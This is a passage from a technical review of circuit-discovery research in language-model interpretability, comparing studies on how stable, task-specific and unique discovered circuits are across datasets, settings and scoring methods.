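To measure how unstable the circuits are, Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and reran circuit discovery with EAP-IG. Two circuits from the same model and task had an average edge overlap of 0.56. The overlap was 0.79 with fresh datasets from the same generator and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. Oddly, resampling changed the circuits more than new data did. The averages may not be fully comparable, since the paraphrase test left out one of the three tasks.

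Settings mattered even more. On a task about years in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, one combination of settings gave a circuit whose overlap with the typical circuit was only 0.09. Méloux and colleagues also replaced the corrupted prompt with random noise added to the embeddings, which lets a researcher adjust the contrast through the amount of noise. Changing that amount changed which edges scored highly.

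However, many of these circuits did not work. On the IOI task in the same Llama model, they had between 3 and 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Differences among failed circuits are weak evidence about whether a model has several good ones. The results do show that a circuit's measured error can depend on the ablation. Two settings selected the same six edges, but the error was 69% when the other edges carried corrupted values and 82% when they carried averages for each position.

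### What recurs within a task and across tasks

A circuit can also be stable merely because the same components score highly on every task. Li and Subramani tested for this in five models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, IOI and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of components as that example's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of components that appeared in at least half of the example circuits.

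One measure, reuse, is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. The other, the specificity gap, is the drop in a task's accuracy from zeroing its own circuit, minus the average drop from zeroing the circuits of the other five tasks.

| Unit | Scoring method | Median reuse | Specificity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
| Heads and MLPs | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
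| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of attention heads and MLPs are stable across examples, but zeroing the addition circuit hurts performance on a science test about as much as zeroing the science test's own circuit. Neuron circuits are specific to their task but change from example to example. The main exception is indirect object identification (IOI), where removing the neuron circuit did not make the models worse at the task.

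The lack of specificity comes mostly from MLPs. In the two Gemma 2 models, over 90% of the components in the EAP-IG circuits were MLPs. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 14 MLPs and three attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. An MLP can get a high score because part of its output differs between the clean and corrupted prompts, but zeroing it removes everything it does. Zeroing would therefore make almost any circuit with whole MLPs look unspecific. Li and Subramani got the same overall result with mean ablation, so zeroing doesn't fully explain it. The shared MLPs may do work that every task needs, such as looking up what a word means.

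The low reuse of neurons looks less damaging given how many neurons each circuit includes. Each example's circuit contains the top 10% of neurons, which is between 23,000 and 35,000 in these models, whereas Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 for subject-verb agreement. Most of the neurons in each circuit may therefore be included only to reach 10%. Reuse of 3.9% is still roughly a thousand neurons, and zeroing the recurring ones did about 51 points more damage than zeroing random neurons. Li and Subramani also tried smaller circuits, and neurons still recurred much less than heads and MLPs, but even the top 1% is more than 2,000 neurons.

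Changing the scoring method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLPs for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. A researcher who compared one task's EAP-IG circuit with another task's RelP circuit would therefore find a large difference that had little to do with the tasks.

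### Letting one dataset have several circuits

Averaging scores over a dataset also assumes that the model handles every example in the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests what happens when this is false by running EAP-IG on Llama 3.1 8B with a mix of addition and entity binding problems, and keeping the top 5% of edges. In entity binding, the prompt includes a fact such as "the key is in box D", and the model must later output what box D contains.

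| Examples used for discovery | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed dataset gave one circuit that worked on both tasks. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity binding circuit. It is best understood as two circuits combined, which cannot be seen from its high faithfulness.

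A more practical worry is that the same kind of mixture can go unnoticed within one task. The study used 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, subject matter or complexity, for example by using three people instead of two in IOI. It found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. A circuit for retrieving the first of several items had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own variant and 0.27 on questions about the eighth item.

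A one-way failure is weak evidence for a second mechanism, because the harder variant could use the same mechanism plus some extra steps, and because any shortfall larger than the sampling noise counts as a failure. The seven pairs that failed both ways are better evidence. Overlap alone would not have reliably identified the failures, since its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that transferred neither way.

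Data-driven circuit discovery sorts the examples before it looks for circuits. The version that the authors tested works as follows:

1. Compute every edge's attribution score on each example separately.
2. For each example, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total absolute score.
3. Use principal component analysis to compress each example's list of marks to 20 numbers.
4. Group similar examples with k-means, which assigns each example to the nearest of several cluster centres.
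5. Run an existing discovery method on each group.

The method sorted a mixture of IOI and repeated-sequence prompts for GPT-2 small into seven groups, none of which contained both tasks. It also did fairly well on the seven pairs that had failed to transfer. All the IOI examples, and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding examples, landed in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. Differences in wording between the variants could explain this sorting, so a stronger test is whether each group's circuit works mainly on its own variant. This pattern was clear for four of the seven pairs, but random groups also showed it for two.

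On the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently better than random ones. The single-task experiments also used a preset number of groups, because the algorithm's automatic choice produced too many. The paper treats the groups as hypotheses about the model, which seems right. The method can find a strong division within a dataset, but not subtle ones reliably.

### The case against a single circuit

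Data-driven discovery allows different examples to have different circuits. Two 2026 papers that share an author, Jingcheng Niu, examine what it means to find several circuits for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue that a task need not have one privileged circuit.

Their method uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep. Every other edge carries zero, so the selected edges have to do the task alone. The search rewards correct answers and small circuits, and it also rewards circuits whose removal breaks the task. After the first run, it adds a penalty for reusing edges:

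$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{\lvert E \rvert}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

where *E* is the set of all edges, *R* the set already used, *l_e* the learned score for an edge and σ a function that turns this score into a value between 0 and 1. The penalty makes the search look for a circuit as different as possible from the earlier ones.

On indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both always ranked the correct name higher, but they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. On eight other benchmark tasks, the pairs overlapped by 5% to 11%. Across 20 runs on IOI, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

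Chen and colleagues explain this with an argument about sums. If each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the answer's score, many sets of edges will have nearly the same total. For example, edges that add 4, 3, 2 and 1 can total 5 as 4 + 1 or as 3 + 2, with no edge in common. A model's edges have an enormous number of possible subsets, and their totals don't need to match exactly because a circuit only has to score the right answer above the alternatives.

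They distinguish their result from backup heads because, in their view, the alternative circuits are already active in the intact model.

Twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly share no edges, yet these share 11, even though the search was designed to avoid reuse. With only those 11 edges, the model gave the right name on more than 90% of prompts. They look like a common core, which Chen and colleagues set out to rule out.

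They reply that the core can be smaller still and that the model can do without any single part of it. Three of the edges together reach 86.7% accuracy without the rest. They form a chain from the embedding to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This is hard to explain if the three edges matter as a chain, since removing a second edge should make little difference once the first is gone.

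Head 10.7 is also a strange part of a circuit for choosing "Mary", because in the intact model it is a negative name mover, which lowers the score of the name it attends to. With no edges into its query or key, it must attend equally to every position in the prompt. It would then lower the score of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", which occurs once, so the circuit would choose "Mary". If that is how the three-edge circuit works, zero ablation has created a name-counting procedure that differs from the mechanism Wang and colleagues found. The prompts that Nainani and colleagues wrote would test this. When "Mary" occurs three times, a circuit that counts names should answer "John", while the full model still prefers "Mary".

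When Chen and colleagues banned all three edges, they could no longer find a good circuit for IOI as a whole. They could still find good circuits when they separated prompts that mention "Mary" first from those that mention "John" first. But within each group, the answer is always the first name or always the second, so a circuit could succeed without detecting which name is repeated.

### The case for one mechanism behind different circuits

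Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, also found differing circuits, but they argue that the differences need not affect what the circuits compute. In their word-copying task, the model reads five random words and a sixth, then ten other words, then the first five again, and should continue with the sixth. To vary the input without changing the task, they drew the words from one of four bands of training-data frequency or from a mixture, which made five conditions. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

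Circuits from different word-frequency bands had average overlaps between 0.37 and 0.76, depending on the model. Circuits from fresh samples of the same band had overlaps between 0.39 and 0.80, so changing the word frequency altered the circuits only slightly more than rerunning the search did. The circuits also worked almost as well on other bands as on their own. In the largest model (1.4 billion parameters), average accuracy was 0.88 on the circuit's own band and 0.86 on the others.

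Makou and colleagues then looked for a shared core. In that model, the edges common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy. But a core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model except the smallest. This suggests that several edges are interchangeable and that the search keeps different ones each time.

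In a further experiment, adding each band's "specific" edges to the strict core helped other bands 81% to 97% as much as the edges' own band. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the added edges probably included many that several bands share, which would help those bands too. The gains on a circuit's own band equal the entire difference between the core and the full circuit, yet the paper also reports that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing.

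The evidence from swapping activations is also limited. Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the final position with the stream from a prompt in another band. The four larger models then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. This result is for the most effective layer, which in some models was the last or second-last. The stream may already contain the answer that late in the model, in which case the swap would work however the model computed it.

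Their best support is a control in which the mechanisms differ. They trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and give a memorized answer, depending on the first token. Ablation confirmed that in six of the models the copying rule depended on attention heads and the memorization rule on MLPs. The same discovery procedure gave circuits with an overlap of 0.21 between rules and 0.79 within a rule. Circuits transferred almost perfectly within a rule, while edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. So the transfer test can detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models where the mechanisms are clearly separate.

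### Where the two cases part

Both papers conclude that the circuit found in a single run is not the only possible one, but they use different search methods and different criteria for what counts as a circuit.

| | Chen and colleagues | Makou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main task | Choose between two names | Copy a word |
| Values on edges outside the circuit | Zero | From the corrupted prompt |
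| Target of the search | The right answer | The full model's output probabilities |
| Source of variety | Penalty for reusing edges | New samples and word frequencies |
| Overlap of two circuits | 0.04 | 0.37 to 0.80 on average |
| Common part | 11 edges in all 20 runs | Edges in three of five conditions |

In one of Chen and colleagues' own experiments, circuits agreed more when they had to reproduce more of what the model does. The experiment ran edge pruning, a similar method, on IOI from different random starts. The lowest overlap between two circuits was 0.06 when a circuit only had to give the right answer, and 0.34 when it had to match all the model's output probabilities. Much of the variety in the first paper may therefore come from testing only which of two names scores higher.

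Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, argues that the variety is not harmless. The study varied seven choices, including the ablation, the corrupted prompts and the evaluation metric, and tried 15,840 combinations on IOI in GPT-2 small, of which 7,561 produced a usable circuit. Half of all pairs of these circuits had an overlap of 0.04 or less. Mahale also used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a statement about where the behaviour happens, as a company might for a regulator. The statements placed the behaviour in early layers for about 48% of the circuits and in late layers for 44%. Even among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs gave conflicting statements about the layers.

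Mahale found that the circuits also behaved differently. Their agreement was barely above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Makou and colleagues reported that pairs of circuits agreed on whether an example was answered correctly in 78% to 93% of cases. These results are closer than they look, because two circuits that are usually right will often agree by chance. If each is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on 82% of examples with a kappa of 0. At the accuracies Makou and colleagues report, chance alone would give roughly 79% to 92% agreement. Their result therefore shows that the circuits usually succeed, but not that they fail on the same examples, as copies of one mechanism might be expected to do.

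Mahale's circuits have the opposite problem, since many may not perform the task. A third of them had only 10 edges. Over half passed a test of how much damage removing them causes, but a circuit can pass that test without being able to work alone. Makou and colleagues checked that nearly all their circuits kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale's result is a serious warning for anyone who wants to present a circuit as evidence, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 small has thousands of working mechanisms for IOI.

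None of these comparisons settles whether the intact model runs several independent mechanisms at once. Makou and colleagues point out that settling this would require ablating several circuits in the same model. Chen and colleagues' first pair of IOI circuits provides a partial test. Removing the first circuit from the full model leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. If the second circuit were an independent route, the model should still do well, but it got the name right only 46% of the time. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is removed. Restoring only those 96 edges would help show which explanation is correct.
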